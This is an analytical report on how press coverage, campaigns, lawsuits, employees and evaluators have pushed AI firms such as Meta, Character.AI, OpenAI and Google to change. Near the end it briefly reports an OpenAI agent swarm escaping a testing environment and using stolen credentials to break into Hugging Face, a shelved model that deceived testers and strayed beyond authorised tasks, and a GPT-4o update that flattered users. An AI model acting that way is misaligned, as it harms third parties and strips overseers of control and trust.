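The Wall Street Journal reported in April 2025 that Meta's chatbots took part in sexual roleplay with users of all ages and that some of the characters were sexualised minors, according to a later news story carried by LexisNexis (2026). In early August 2025, Reuters sent Meta questions about an internal document of more than 200 pages that defined what the company's chatbots could do. The document allowed them to have romantic or sensual conversations with children. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved the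 rules.

Reuters published its findings on 14 August. By then Meta had deleted the passages on flirting and romantic roleplay with children, which it said it did after receiving questions from Reuters. Dawn's *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold sensual chats with kids* (2025), which carries the report, quotes Meta spokesman Andy Stone calling the passages erroneous. Stone also admitted that Meta had enforced its ban on such conversations inconsistently.

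This is strong evidence that the reporters caused the deletion, because Meta itself gave the date and the reason. Senator Hawley demanded Meta's records only on 15 August, after the deletion, and complained in *Hawley Letter to Meta re AI Chatbots Engaging Romantically with Kids* (Hawley, 2025) that Meta "made retractions only after this alarming content came to light". So Congress can't have prompted the edit directly, though Meta could easily have predicted how politicians would react.

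Stone said Meta had not revised other passages that Reuters had flagged. The document also allowed a chatbot to write a paragraph arguing that Black people are less intelligent than white people, and to invent a story about a living British royal having a sexually transmitted disease if it added that the story was false. Meta had no comment on either example.

The same reporters asked about all of these passages at once, so press attention alone can't explain why Meta removed some and left others. Sexual conversations with children were much harder to defend, and they could prompt action from prosecutors and legislators as well as anger from parents. Meta also probably lost very little by deleting the permission for these conversations.

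The Journal's April story was not enough to change the written rules, which still contained the passages in August. The story exposed what the chatbots did, which a company can blame on poor enforcement, whereas Reuters had the document that permitted the behavior. Vox similarly obtained signed letters, which made it difficult for OpenAI to describe its exit terms as an accident.

### Where the courts take over

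Meta made its biggest change to the product five months after the Reuters report. On 23 January 2026, the company said it would stop teenagers from using its AI characters until it had a version suitable for them. The pause also covered people who claimed to be adults but whom Meta's software suspected of being teenagers, according to Associated Press' *Meta pauses teen access to AI characters* (2026).

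Oreskovic (2026), in *Meta halts teen access to AI characters*, noted that Meta announced the halt quietly, in an update to an October blog post, and that a trial in New Mexico was due to begin within days. The timing suggests that the trial influenced the decision much more than the press did. The reporting may still have contributed indirectly by making Meta's chatbots a bigger liability in front of a jury.

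New Mexico won the first jury verdict in the country against Meta over child safety. In August 2026, Meta reached a settlement with 51 other attorneys general, which still needs a judge's approval. Gioino (2026) reported in *Meta’s $18 billion settlement leaves out the child protections* that New Mexico's attorney general considers the settlement weaker than what the state had already secured. The settled case concerned features of Instagram and Facebook that lead children to use them compulsively, according to the California Attorney General, so it doesn't show that Meta has accepted binding limits on its chatbots.

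Meta has added supervision since the pause. In July 2026 it said it would alert parents if a teenager's conversations with its AI suggested a risk of suicide (ABC News, *Meta says it will alert parents*, 2026). In October it let parents see which topics their children had asked about, but not the conversations themselves (Hutchinson, *Meta adds parental oversight to Meta AI app*, 2026). These tools are for teenagers who still talk to Meta's AI, so the January pause on characters was far from a complete ban. Meta announced the July alerts about a month before the attorneys general took it to trial, so it is again hard to give the press much of the credit.

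Character.AI faced lawsuits well before it restricted minors' use of its chatbots. Megan Garcia sued after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, took his own life in February 2024. She alleged that he had become emotionally dependent on one of the company's chatbots. Other families also sued. On 29 October 2025, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chats for users under 18 by 25 November. Nolan (2025), in *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots*, reported the decision in the context of mounting lawsuits and pressure from regulators.

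Much of the press coverage of Character.AI was about the lawsuits against it, so there is little basis for attributing a separate effect to the coverage. Reporting can make a lawsuit more damaging, but the company would have faced legal costs even if few people had read about the case. Dawn reported that Character.AI has since agreed in principle to settle suits in four states on undisclosed terms.

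Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, reports that the age limit took effect on schedule and also lists a two-hour daily limit for teenagers. The age limit was a larger concession than Meta's edit, because talking freely with characters is the main thing Character.AI offers. How well it protects children depends on whether the company can identify those who lie about their age. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) raised doubts about this the day after the announcement.

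The change also carried a risk. A bioethics professor at the University of California, Berkeley, warned in KQED's *AI Safety Expert Warns Parents to Watch Kids* that teenagers who lost an AI companion too abruptly might harm themselves. A firm under pressure to act quickly may choose the measure that is easiest to announce, even when a gradual one would be safer.

### Customers who left over the Pentagon deal

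Customers can also punish a firm without waiting for a court ruling. On 27 February 2026, OpenAI announced an agreement to run its models on the Pentagon's classified networks, after Anthropic had refused to grant similar access. A campaign called QuitGPT urged people to leave ChatGPT. OECD's *Public Boycott of OpenAI After Pentagon AI Deal* (2026), an AI incident database entry, reports more than 1.5 million participants and links the protest to fears of autonomous weapons and mass surveillance.

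Tech Newsday's *QuitGPT* (2026) reports US figures for that weekend from Sensor Tower, a company that tracks app use. Uninstalls of ChatGPT's mobile app almost quadrupled from Friday to Saturday, rising by 295%. The app's downloads fell by 13% on Saturday and another 5% on Sunday, which would leave them about 17% below Friday's level. Downloads of Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, rose by 37% on Friday and 51% on Saturday, roughly doubling over the two days.

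Claude became the most popular iPhone app that Saturday, while one-star reviews of ChatGPT in Apple's store rose by 775%, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Customers had an unusually good opportunity to reward one firm and punish another, because the maker of a well-known alternative had just refused the kind of deal they objected to.

These percentages don't show how many customers OpenAI lost, because Sensor Tower's uninstall figure is a rate of change over a single day. QuitGPT later claimed 2.5 million supporters. FOX 13's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* explains that this number included people who had cancelled a subscription, pledged to stop using the app, or simply shared news of the boycott. ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users. Even if all 2.5 million had used it every week and left for good, the loss would have been

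$$\frac{2.5}{900} \approx 0.3\%$$

In the worked game theory examples, safe development became profitable only when somewhere between 11% and 31% of users were vigilant. The 0.3% figure may understate the boycott's harm to OpenAI if most of those who left were paying subscribers. But ChatGPT still had 250.5 million daily mobile users worldwide, according to ContentGrip's *ChatGPT uninstalls spike after OpenAI’s defense partnership sparks backlash*, and people who deleted the app in anger could reinstall it a few weeks later.

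Opposition to the US and Israeli attack on Iran, which happened the same Saturday, is a serious rival explanation for the spike. SlashGear's *Cries To 'Cancel ChatGPT' Grow Over Recent Department Of Defense Deal* interpreted the uninstalls this way, and in a Washington Post poll the next day, 52% of Americans opposed the strikes. The war can't explain the rise in Claude's downloads on Friday, the day before the attack, but it may have made the argument about the contract more urgent.

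Altman responded within days. eWeek's *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge 295% After OpenAI Accepts Pentagon Contract* reported that he wrote, "We shouldn’t have rushed to get this out on Friday", and announced plans to amend the contract to rule out using OpenAI's systems for domestic surveillance of US citizens. The backlash probably influenced him, since the admission was unflattering, though he offered to amend the contract rather than cancel it.

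A signed amendment would be binding, whereas an announced plan changes only what the company has said. But the amendment would be an unusual constraint, because only OpenAI and the government could enforce it. Customers who had left over surveillance could not check how the Pentagon used a model on a classified network. The change Altman described also applied only to people in one country and didn't address the fear of autonomous weapons.

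The government had excluded Anthropic from working with official agencies, a decision that Altman himself called "very bad". A firm in Anthropic's position could gain customers by refusing a contract but lose more from the government's response.

### Firings that OpenAI did not reverse

Heavy press coverage sometimes achieves little. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. The researchers alleged that OpenAI had punished them for speaking up about safety or for working with outside researchers, while OpenAI said they had mishandled sensitive information. The dispute drew national coverage, including CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). OpenAI was still defending the dismissals on 9 October, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's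 commitment to safety* (2026).

OpenAI said it agreed with the researchers' recommendations, including continued work with outside evaluators. But Altman had already promised on 12 September to expand evaluators' access, so the October coverage can't have produced that commitment and at most prompted OpenAI to repeat it.

In 2024 OpenAI had backed down within a week over a similar issue, the freedom of its staff to speak. Vox had signed documents to publish in that case, whereas Korbak said that OpenAI had given no reasons in writing, and the company's version depended on internal records. Reporters could print both accounts but had no obvious way to settle which was true. OpenAI may also have been right about the policy violations, in which case keeping to its decision was not a failure of accountability.

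The remedies also differed in difficulty. OpenAI could easily release former staff from a clause, but reinstating the researchers would have meant taking back people it had publicly accused of misconduct.

### The cases people remember

Famous cases are a poor guide to how often press exposure works. An exposure that gets a firm to back down makes a better story than one the firm ignores, so people retell it and researchers find it more easily. Suppose, for illustration, that firms change their conduct after 10 out of 100 exposures, and that people remember 8 of those 10 cases but only 9 of the other 90. Someone counting the remembered cases would conclude that exposure works nearly half the time (8 of 17), when the true rate is 10%.

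Most of the cases above ended in some change. Allmendinger and colleagues studied AI incidents and investor filings without selecting incidents by fame, and in their sample firms added a missing type of risk to their filings after only 9% of incidents. The two results measure different things, since a firm can fix a product without telling investors about the risk. Still, the gap is a good reason not to treat OpenAI's exit agreements as typical.

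Firms also influence which problems become known. Nolan (2026) argues in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that AI labs alone currently decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. Reporters learned about the exit agreements and Meta's rules from documents, and anyone could see that ChatGPT had become too flattering. The well-known cases therefore mostly concern faults that users can see or employees can document, not dangerous results in unreleased models.

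Firms moved fastest when they could fix the problem with a letter, an edit or an older version of the software.

| Case | What came out | How fast the firm moved | Rung reached | Strongest rival cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's exit agreements, 2024 | Leavers risked losing equity unless they promised not to criticise the firm | Six days after the first story | Third, close to the fourth | OpenAI said it had already found the problem |
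| GPT-4o update, 2025 | The model flattered users and endorsed delusions | Three days after release | Third | Fear of losing customers |
| Meta's chatbot rules, 2025 | Rules allowed romantic conversations with children | Less than two weeks after Reuters' questions, before publication | Third, for some passages only | Fear of legislators and prosecutors |
| Meta's AI characters, 2026 | Earlier reports of sexual roleplay with minors | Five months after Reuters' story | Third, described as temporary | Trial due within days |
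| Character.AI's age limit, 2025 | Families alleged that chatbots had harmed their children | About a year after lawsuits began to accumulate | Third | Lawsuits and regulators |
| OpenAI's Pentagon deal, 2026 | OpenAI accepted classified military work after Anthropic refused | Days | First; a signed amendment would be the fourth | War with Iran, for the uninstalls |
| OpenAI's firings, 2026 | Three safety researchers alleged retaliation | No reversal by 9 October | None | None needed, as nothing changed |

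## Cases of organised campaigns, complaints and lawsuits

An organisation can pursue a firm for years, lobby the officials who supervise it, and sometimes sue, while a reporter can embarrass a firm into a quick fix but usually has to move on to another story. The campaign over OpenAI's restructuring did most of what an organisation can do, and it left an extensive written record.

### OpenAI's plan to end nonprofit control

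OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit with a mission to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. It defines AGI as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. In 2019 it set up a for-profit company to raise money. The nonprofit's board controlled the company and capped investors' profits, and anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit.

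In November 2023, OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman and then had to reinstate him. Two months later, Public Citizen (2024), an American consumer group, urged California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to investigate whether to seek the dissolution of OpenAI's nonprofit. The group thought OpenAI had stopped behaving like a charity. It wanted OpenAI to operate as an ordinary business and pay a fully separate nonprofit for control, according to The Markup's *California Is Investigating OpenAI’s Conversion To a For-Profit Company* (2025). One precedent was Blue Cross of California, a health insurer that moved assets to a for-profit subsidiary in the 1990s and then gave two foundations more than $3 billion in stock.

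Reuters reported in September 2024 that OpenAI planned to move control of its business to a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must consider a stated public benefit as well as its shareholders. That December, OpenAI announced a plan under which the corporation would run the business and the nonprofit would do charitable work in areas such as health care and education.

Opposition grew in April 2025. KQED's *Calls Grow for OpenAI to Make Good on Its Promises* reports that more than 50 Californian labour and nonprofit groups petitioned Bonta. A second coalition of legal experts, nonprofits and former OpenAI employees, Not For Private Gain (2025), wrote to Bonta and to Kathy Jennings, the attorney general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated. This coalition disagreed with Public Citizen about the remedy, arguing that no amount of money would serve the mission as well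 as control of a leading AI company.

The coalition had to persuade officials because it could not easily enforce OpenAI's mission itself. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents the people a charity is meant to benefit, which in OpenAI's case means everyone. The signatories therefore warned Bonta and Jennings that they would lose their power to protect the mission if the nonprofit gave up control.

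On 5 May 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. Its chair, Bret Taylor, wrote that the board had decided this "after hearing from civic leaders" and talking to both attorneys general.

The reversal was only partial. OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), sent to Bonta ten days later, said that the corporation's directors would have to balance the mission against the interests of shareholders and others affected by its conduct. The nonprofit would appoint those directors and could remove them, but would no longer manage the business directly.

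### What the attorneys general obtained

In October 2025 both attorneys general agreed not to oppose the restructuring, on conditions. The agreement that OpenAI signed with the California Attorney General (2025) includes these:

- On safety and security, the corporation's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests.
- The Safety and Security Committee stays under the nonprofit and can halt a model's release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.
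- The committee's chair may not be a director of the corporation but can attend all its board meetings.
- The nonprofit must give 21 days' notice before it consents to certain changes, such as a new mission for the corporation or the loss of its own right to appoint directors.
- Senior executives must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter.

A court in San Francisco would settle disputes over the agreement, and neither side can end it alone. These terms make it a binding constraint, the highest level on the ladder of outcomes.

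Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) compares the result with OpenAI's original plan and with the structure it replaced:

| Safeguard | Structure since 2019 | Plan of December 2024 | Outcome in October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission comes before profit | Yes | No | Only on safety and security |
| Nonprofit control | Full management control | None | Safety and security decisions, and appointing directors |
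| Oversight by attorneys general | Yes | No | Yes, over the nonprofit's remaining powers and the agreed conditions |
| Majority-independent board | Yes | Not required | Required |
| Nonprofit governs AGI | Yes | No | No |
| Promise to stop competing with, and help, a safety-conscious project close to AGI | Yes | No by default | Yes, in a published charter |
| Nonprofit's financial share | About 2%, plus all profits above the cap | About 9–19%, no profits above a cap | 26%, possible extra shares, no profits above a cap |

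The coalition recovered much of what it wanted on safety, but investors got the two changes that could be worth most to them: the end of the profit caps and of the nonprofit's right to govern AGI.

The nonprofit's stake was worth about $130 billion, compared with the $30 billion reported in January 2025. Much of that increase came from OpenAI's rising value. A 26% stake worth $130 billion implies that OpenAI was worth $500 billion, so a stake of 9% to 19% would have been worth $45 billion to $95 billion. The larger stake therefore added $35 billion to $85 billion. But the nonprofit lost its claim to profits above the cap, which could have been worth far more if OpenAI became enormously profitable.

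The safety conditions also have weak points. Except for the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, the same people sat on both boards at the time of the deal, so the nonprofit's directors mostly supervise themselves. Shareholders can remove directors by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. The promise to help a rival that is close to AGI is not in the corporation's certificate of incorporation, and the coalition thinks it would have to be there to be legally binding.

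*The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era*, an article in the newsletter Obsolete, reports that legal experts repeatedly told its author that OpenAI should have had to prove the change would advance its mission. The article concludes that the attorneys general's decision was political, since both are elected and OpenAI had become one of the most powerful organisations in the world.

### Elon Musk's lawsuit

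Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now has a competing AI business, sued to stop the restructuring. California Attorney General Rob Bonta declined to join the case in April 2025. His office did not see how the suit served the public interest and thought Musk appeared to want OpenAI's charitable assets for his own purposes, according to Tong's *California attorney general declines to join Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*.

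The case went to trial a year later. Ruwitch (2026) reported that Musk wanted OpenAI and its investor Microsoft to hand up to $150 billion to the nonprofit, and that he also sought to remove Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and break up the for-profit company. On 18 May 2026, after deliberating for about two hours, a nine-person jury found that Musk had sued too late. The jury's role was only advisory, but the judge accepted its verdict, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

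According to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI wins courtroom battle as jury rejects Musk lawsuit*, the jurors never considered whether OpenAI's founders had broken their promises. The verdict is therefore not evidence that OpenAI kept to its mission. It does show how much the outcome depends on who brings a case and when. Two attorneys general obtained binding conditions without suing, while Musk, one of the world's richest people, won nothing at trial.

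### Would the attorneys general have acted alone?

Delaware would almost certainly have reviewed the plan without a campaign. Jennings opened her review on 9 October 2024 in response to news of the restructuring, six months before the April letters. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) attributes OpenAI's reversal to "engagement and prompting" by Jennings and Bonta, and does not mention campaigners. It also says she had focused from the start on the safety mission, the nonprofit's control and fair treatment of the nonprofit. If so, the coalition was asking for things that one of the two officials already wanted.

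It is less clear whether Public Citizen prompted the investigation in California. Bonta told Fortune (2025) in October 2025 that his office had been investigating for "the last year and a half". If he meant that literally, the investigation began around April 2024, three months after Public Citizen's first letter and five months before Reuters reported the restructuring plan, so the group may have prompted it. But Bonta may have been rounding, and he described it as an investigation into the restructuring, which was not yet public in April.

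OpenAI's thanks to "civic leaders" are also weaker evidence than they seem, because the company may have been thanking people other than the petitioners. It did not name the leaders, and it had recently set up a commission to learn from civic leaders who shared its vision. In its response to the petition, OpenAI accused the petitioners of "serious misconceptions".

The changes made after May are better evidence of the coalition's influence. In May, OpenAI was still planning to let directors weigh shareholders' interests in every decision, and one of the coalition's main objections was to putting profit on a level with the mission. By October, directors could no longer consider those interests when deciding on safety and security. The campaigners say the final deal addressed many of the concerns in their further letter of 12 May. But deaths linked to ChatGPT are a serious alternative explanation.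 They gave the attorneys general their own reason to demand more on safety, and in September the attorneys general wrote angrily to OpenAI's board about them.

In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *OpenAI*, Tyler Whitmer, a lawyer who helped lead the coalition, doubted that without public advocacy the attorneys general would have considered every issue as important or felt as confident opposing such a wealthy company. Whitmer has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but it is plausible because the coalition gave busy public offices a detailed legal argument and a list of safeguards to check.

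The campaigners probably had less influence on the price. Jennings hired an investment bank, Moelis & Company, to analyse the deal, whereas the coalition lacked the figures to judge whether the nonprofit's stake was fair. Without the campaign, the attorneys general would probably still have kept some form of nonprofit control, but they might have settled for weaker safety conditions. Their internal records could show whether any condition came from the coalition's letters.

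Much now depends on whether the safety committee uses its powers. Whitmer worried that its four members would have to work as volunteers without their own staff, although OpenAI must give the nonprofit reasonable access to its employees and models.

### Subpoenas to the critics

While fighting Musk in court, OpenAI sent subpoenas to nonprofits that had criticised it. At least seven groups received them, according to Particle News, and only one had taken part in the Musk case, by filing a supporting brief. OpenAI asked for information about donors and for all communications mentioning Musk, Meta or its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. It also asked the Midas Project, a small watchdog that tracks AI firms' promises, for its communications with journalists.

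Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said the company wanted to find out whether competitors had ties to its critics. He argued that the advocacy group Encode had become part of the wider case by siding with Musk early on. According to The Decoder, Kwon also said that OpenAI was not suing Encode and that having a sheriff deliver a subpoena was standard procedure.

OpenAI had some reason to be suspicious. Musk was a competitor, and in December 2024 Meta had urged Bonta to block the restructuring. OpenAI had told Bonta in May 2025 that its detractors had "sponsored a false narrative", but months later Kwon was still asking who had funded the campaigns. The groups, including Encode, the Midas Project and the San Francisco Foundation, denied taking any money from Musk. They considered the subpoenas an attempt to intimidate them, and some OpenAI employees publicly questioned the tactic.

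Nobody seems to have measured the effect on the groups' funding or willingness to speak. The groups did report problems, including insurers refusing to cover them. Encode had only three full-time staff, and its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, called the episode "the most stressful period of my professional life" in a statement quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI #15*.

At least two of the groups carried on. Calvin signed Not For Private Gain's assessment of the restructuring in November 2025, and the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking the law in February 2026. Any group that quietly dropped a project after receiving a subpoena, or chose an easier target after seeing the coverage, would be much harder to identify.

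### Google's late safety report

Some campaigns concern a single promise. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025 without publishing anything about its safety testing. According to a timeline by the campaign group PauseAI, Google's head of product for Gemini told TechCrunch that there was no model card, a document describing a model and its safety tests, because the release was "experimental". On 9 April, Nolan and Kahn (2025) reported in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report* that the omission appeared to break promises Google had made to the US government and at international summits. Google published a first report within a month of the release, but it did not mention any external testing.

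PauseAI's British members emailed their members of Parliament, and 60 parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking its commitments when it released an AI model. They included Des Browne, a former defence secretary, and Beeban Kidron, who campaigns on digital rights. The signatories wrote that the release "sets a dangerous precedent" and asked Google to clarify its commitment, TIME reported. Google's answers showed that it had shared the model with the UK's AI Security Institute only after releasing it.

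The letter came out on 29 August, so it can't have caused Google to publish the April report. Earlier press coverage could have, although Google may have planned to publish it anyway. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) covered the complaint again almost five months after the first coverage. The campaign brought out a fact about testing that Google had not volunteered, but it seems to have won no new commitment from the company. The signatories had no power as individuals to make Google test or publish earlier.

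### An alleged breach of California's AI law

By early 2026, campaigners in California could accuse an AI firm of breaking the law as well as its own promises. SB 53, the state's frontier AI law, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. In February, the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken this law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model.

The dispute was over one passage in OpenAI's safety framework. OpenAI had treated the model as a high cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project read the passage to mean that the company therefore also needed safeguards against the model deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities, and OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place.

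OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that this reading was wrong and that the company was complying with the law, but conceded that its wording was "ambiguous". It said it had clarified in the model's safety report that the extra safeguards were necessary only if high cyber risk came "in conjunction with" an ability to act independently for long periods. The Midas Project replied that OpenAI should have cleared up any ambiguity before the release.

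Tyler Johnston, the group's founder, called the alleged violation especially embarrassing because the law requires so little. A firm can write its own plan and change it later, as long as it is honest and follows the plan in the meantime. Penalties could reach millions of dollars. The attorney general's office told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing the law but would not confirm or deny an investigation. There is no public finding against OpenAI.

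If OpenAI's reading is right, it did not break the law. But the case shows how a vague framework can protect a firm even when the law requires the firm to follow it. Developers write the text that regulators must enforce, so they have little incentive to make it precise. A watchdog can at least find the ambiguity and make the firm commit publicly to one interpretation.

### The suit to stop frontier development

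In the most ambitious case, Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco Superior Court on 12 November 2026. The groups want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models, according to Swenson's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) also covers the case.

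The suit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, a general statute against unlawful and unfair business practices. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), the plaintiffs list five practices they consider unlawful, including recursive self-improvement (in which AI systems help build better AI systems) and developing AGI or superintelligence. As evidence, they cite cyberattacks by AI systems and the companies' own warnings that the technology could destroy humanity. As of 13 November, no defendant had filed a response and no court had ruled.

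The groups bringing the new lawsuit are asking for far more than Attorneys General Bonta and Jennings obtained from OpenAI. The attorneys general relied on a charity's stated purpose and their clear authority to protect it. The groups have to convince a judge that a general business law can stop a whole line of research at five companies. Even if they succeed, the order would not bind other developers.

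AI firms' own warnings are awkward evidence for them to answer, since they can hardly dismiss the dangers as fantasy. But if opponents use frank statements about catastrophic risk against the firms in court, executives may make fewer of them, and the public would lose a useful source of information.

Anthropic announced its pre-training delay 18 days after the suit, but the suit probably did not cause the delay, since the biggest labs had already endorsed a slower pace in September.

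### Whom do campaign groups represent?

OpenAI's questions about funding raise a fair objection to all of these groups. Donors can decide which campaigns survive, so a group might emphasise the risks its funders worry about, or help one company by attacking another. The public did not elect these groups and has no simple way to remove one that misrepresents the public's interests.

The groups deny the most specific accusation, that they took money from Musk. The Midas Project also pointed out that it had harshly criticised Musk's AI company. A group's funding does not settle whether its argument is right, and anyone can compare OpenAI's safety framework with its conduct.

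Opinion polls show public support for some of the groups' aims, such as independent review of powerful AI systems. The lawsuit to stop frontier development goes much further, and people who think AI is moving too fast don't necessarily want a judge to stop its development.

The campaigners disagree about what the public interest requires. Not For Private Gain called the final OpenAI deal a "substantial improvement" on the original plan, while Public Citizen's co-president, Robert Weissman, called it "impermissible", so they can't both speak for the public. In that case, though, two elected officials, Bonta and Jennings, heard the competing arguments and made the decision. Unlike Weissman, they answer to voters, who can remove them from office.

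Funding from AI firms deserves the same suspicion. OpenAI has promised $50 million to nonprofits and mission-focused organisations, and its restructured foundation plans to spend $25 billion on health and AI resilience. A charity that hopes for some of that money has a reason to soften its criticism of the company.

Groups could answer part of the criticism by publishing the names of their large donors. A subpoena from the company they criticise is a worse way to get that information, because donors may reasonably fear what the company will do with it.

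## What employees and outside evaluators report from inside the firms

Most of what an AI firm does about safety cannot be seen in its products. From May 2025 to April 2026, for example, Anthropic's filters against biological weapons did not run on 133 million chats with contractors, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Customers could not have discovered this by testing Claude. The public knows because Anthropic disclosed it in a risk report on 14 August 2026.

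Most outside assessments still rely on public information and public products, according to *Frontier AI Auditing*. Nobody can tell from these exactly how a firm ran a safety test, or whether it toned down or withheld a bad result. Employees and outside evaluators with privileged access might know, but both depend on the firm, employees for their jobs and evaluators for their access.

### Do staff notice bad headlines?

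*Going public* (Groves, Peppin and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews with 12 people between September 2022 and January 2023. Nine worked at commercial AI labs, from start-ups to very large companies, and three were outside experts. The interviews were mainly about whether labs involve the public in designing AI, but some answers concerned outside pressure. One employee of a large company said the previous five years of headlines about the industry "didn't affect share price, or revenue".

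This is one person's remark, made before any firm had signed the White House commitments. It is also about money, and a firm could change a safety practice without its share price moving. An employee looking back over five years could also easily miss the small, brief falls in share prices that King and Soule found after protests.

The sample probably leans towards people who are frustrated with their employers. Groves and colleagues recruited through recommendations and their own contacts, and looked for people interested in responsible AI. Three of the 12 participants did not agree to be quoted, so the published quotations may also leave out some of the most cautious people.

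The other answers suggest that reputation matters inside firms, though not always helpfully. Some interviewees worried about how their work with the public would look to outsiders, and the researchers thought this discouraged firms from experimenting with such work. Staff at larger companies often had to justify work on bias and fairness by explaining how it would increase revenue. The employee who dismissed the headlines also recalled a project in which members of the public took part, and being told to "go back and get a different answer" from them.

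The same employee thought AI companies "just look at each other". If that is right, critics may achieve more by persuading one firm to act first than by criticising the whole industry. Most interviewees wanted some regulation to encourage public participation, although this employee expected companies to look for ways around it.

### Two open letters from employees

Staff have also put pressure on their employers together. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were not enough, because those laws mostly protect people who report illegal conduct and many of the risks from AI were not yet illegal. They asked companies for four things:

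- no agreements that stop people criticising the company over risks
- an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation
- a culture that accepts open criticism
- no retaliation against staff who go public after other channels have failed

OpenAI had released most former staff from its exit agreements before the letter appeared, so the letter can't have caused that change. OpenAI published its policy against retaliation in January 2026, about a year and a half after the letter. By then the company had also faced a whistleblower complaint, questions from senators and a new California law, so the letter was at most one influence among several on the policy.

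The second letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, was published on 28 July 2026 and had far more signatures. In it, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to back an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace on 12 September.

The employees and their bosses may have been reacting to the same events, which would explain the timing without reference to the letter. In July, OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a hub for sharing AI models. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) attributes the growing support for a slowdown among researchers and industry leaders to incidents like this and to an apparent acceleration in AI progress.

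Still, the letter may have made it easier for chief executives to call for a slowdown, since they knew many of their staff would approve. It is also unusual evidence of opinion inside the firms, because employees who own shares could lose money if development slows. But the signatories were self-selected, so the letter can't show what most employees think.

The employees had asked for government support for an international effort, and the September accord did not give them that.

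### The dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni about two months after the second letter. CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* reports the company's first explanation. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press story from 9 October, gives both sides.

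OpenAI said an investigation had found that the researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It denied that the firings were about safety concerns or speaking out, but did not describe what the three had done.

Korbak said he was told that OpenAI fired him over how he had communicated with METR, the evaluator it had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He said that talking to METR was his job and that nobody gave him more detail. Balesni had been working with other companies on ways to keep AI systems monitorable. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the researchers said he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

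Both accounts could be partly true. A researcher might break a confidentiality policy by telling an evaluator something important about safety. The dispute would then be about whether the policy gives staff enough freedom to speak to evaluators.

The researchers also feared that OpenAI's communication about the firings had discouraged others from disagreeing openly about safety. Nobody has measured this effect, but it would affect evaluators as well as staff, because METR relies partly on interviews with employees. Employees who think they could lose their jobs for talking to METR will be more careful about what they say, even if OpenAI had good grounds for these dismissals.

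The law protects only some disclosures. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, bars developers of frontier models from retaliating against staff who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law, but it covers only staff who work on the risk of critical safety incidents. The danger need not be illegal, which partly meets what the 2024 signatories wanted. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel.

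California's SB 53 protects reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities, and managers or colleagues who can act on the problem. It does not list journalists or private evaluators such as METR, so it might not protect a researcher who confided in METR without the company's approval.

### A model that failed its tests

Some important safety decisions seem to begin with a firm's staff. On 28 September 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model had not met OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal, which Reuters cited, reported that the model had shown more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks.

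The public had never used the model, so its behaviour could not have prompted customer complaints or a campaign. By contrast, OpenAI withdrew the flattering GPT-4o update after users complained. Outside pressure could still have led OpenAI to set a higher standard or enforce it more strictly. Altman mentioned public anxiety when he discussed the halt, but the company gave the test results as its reason.

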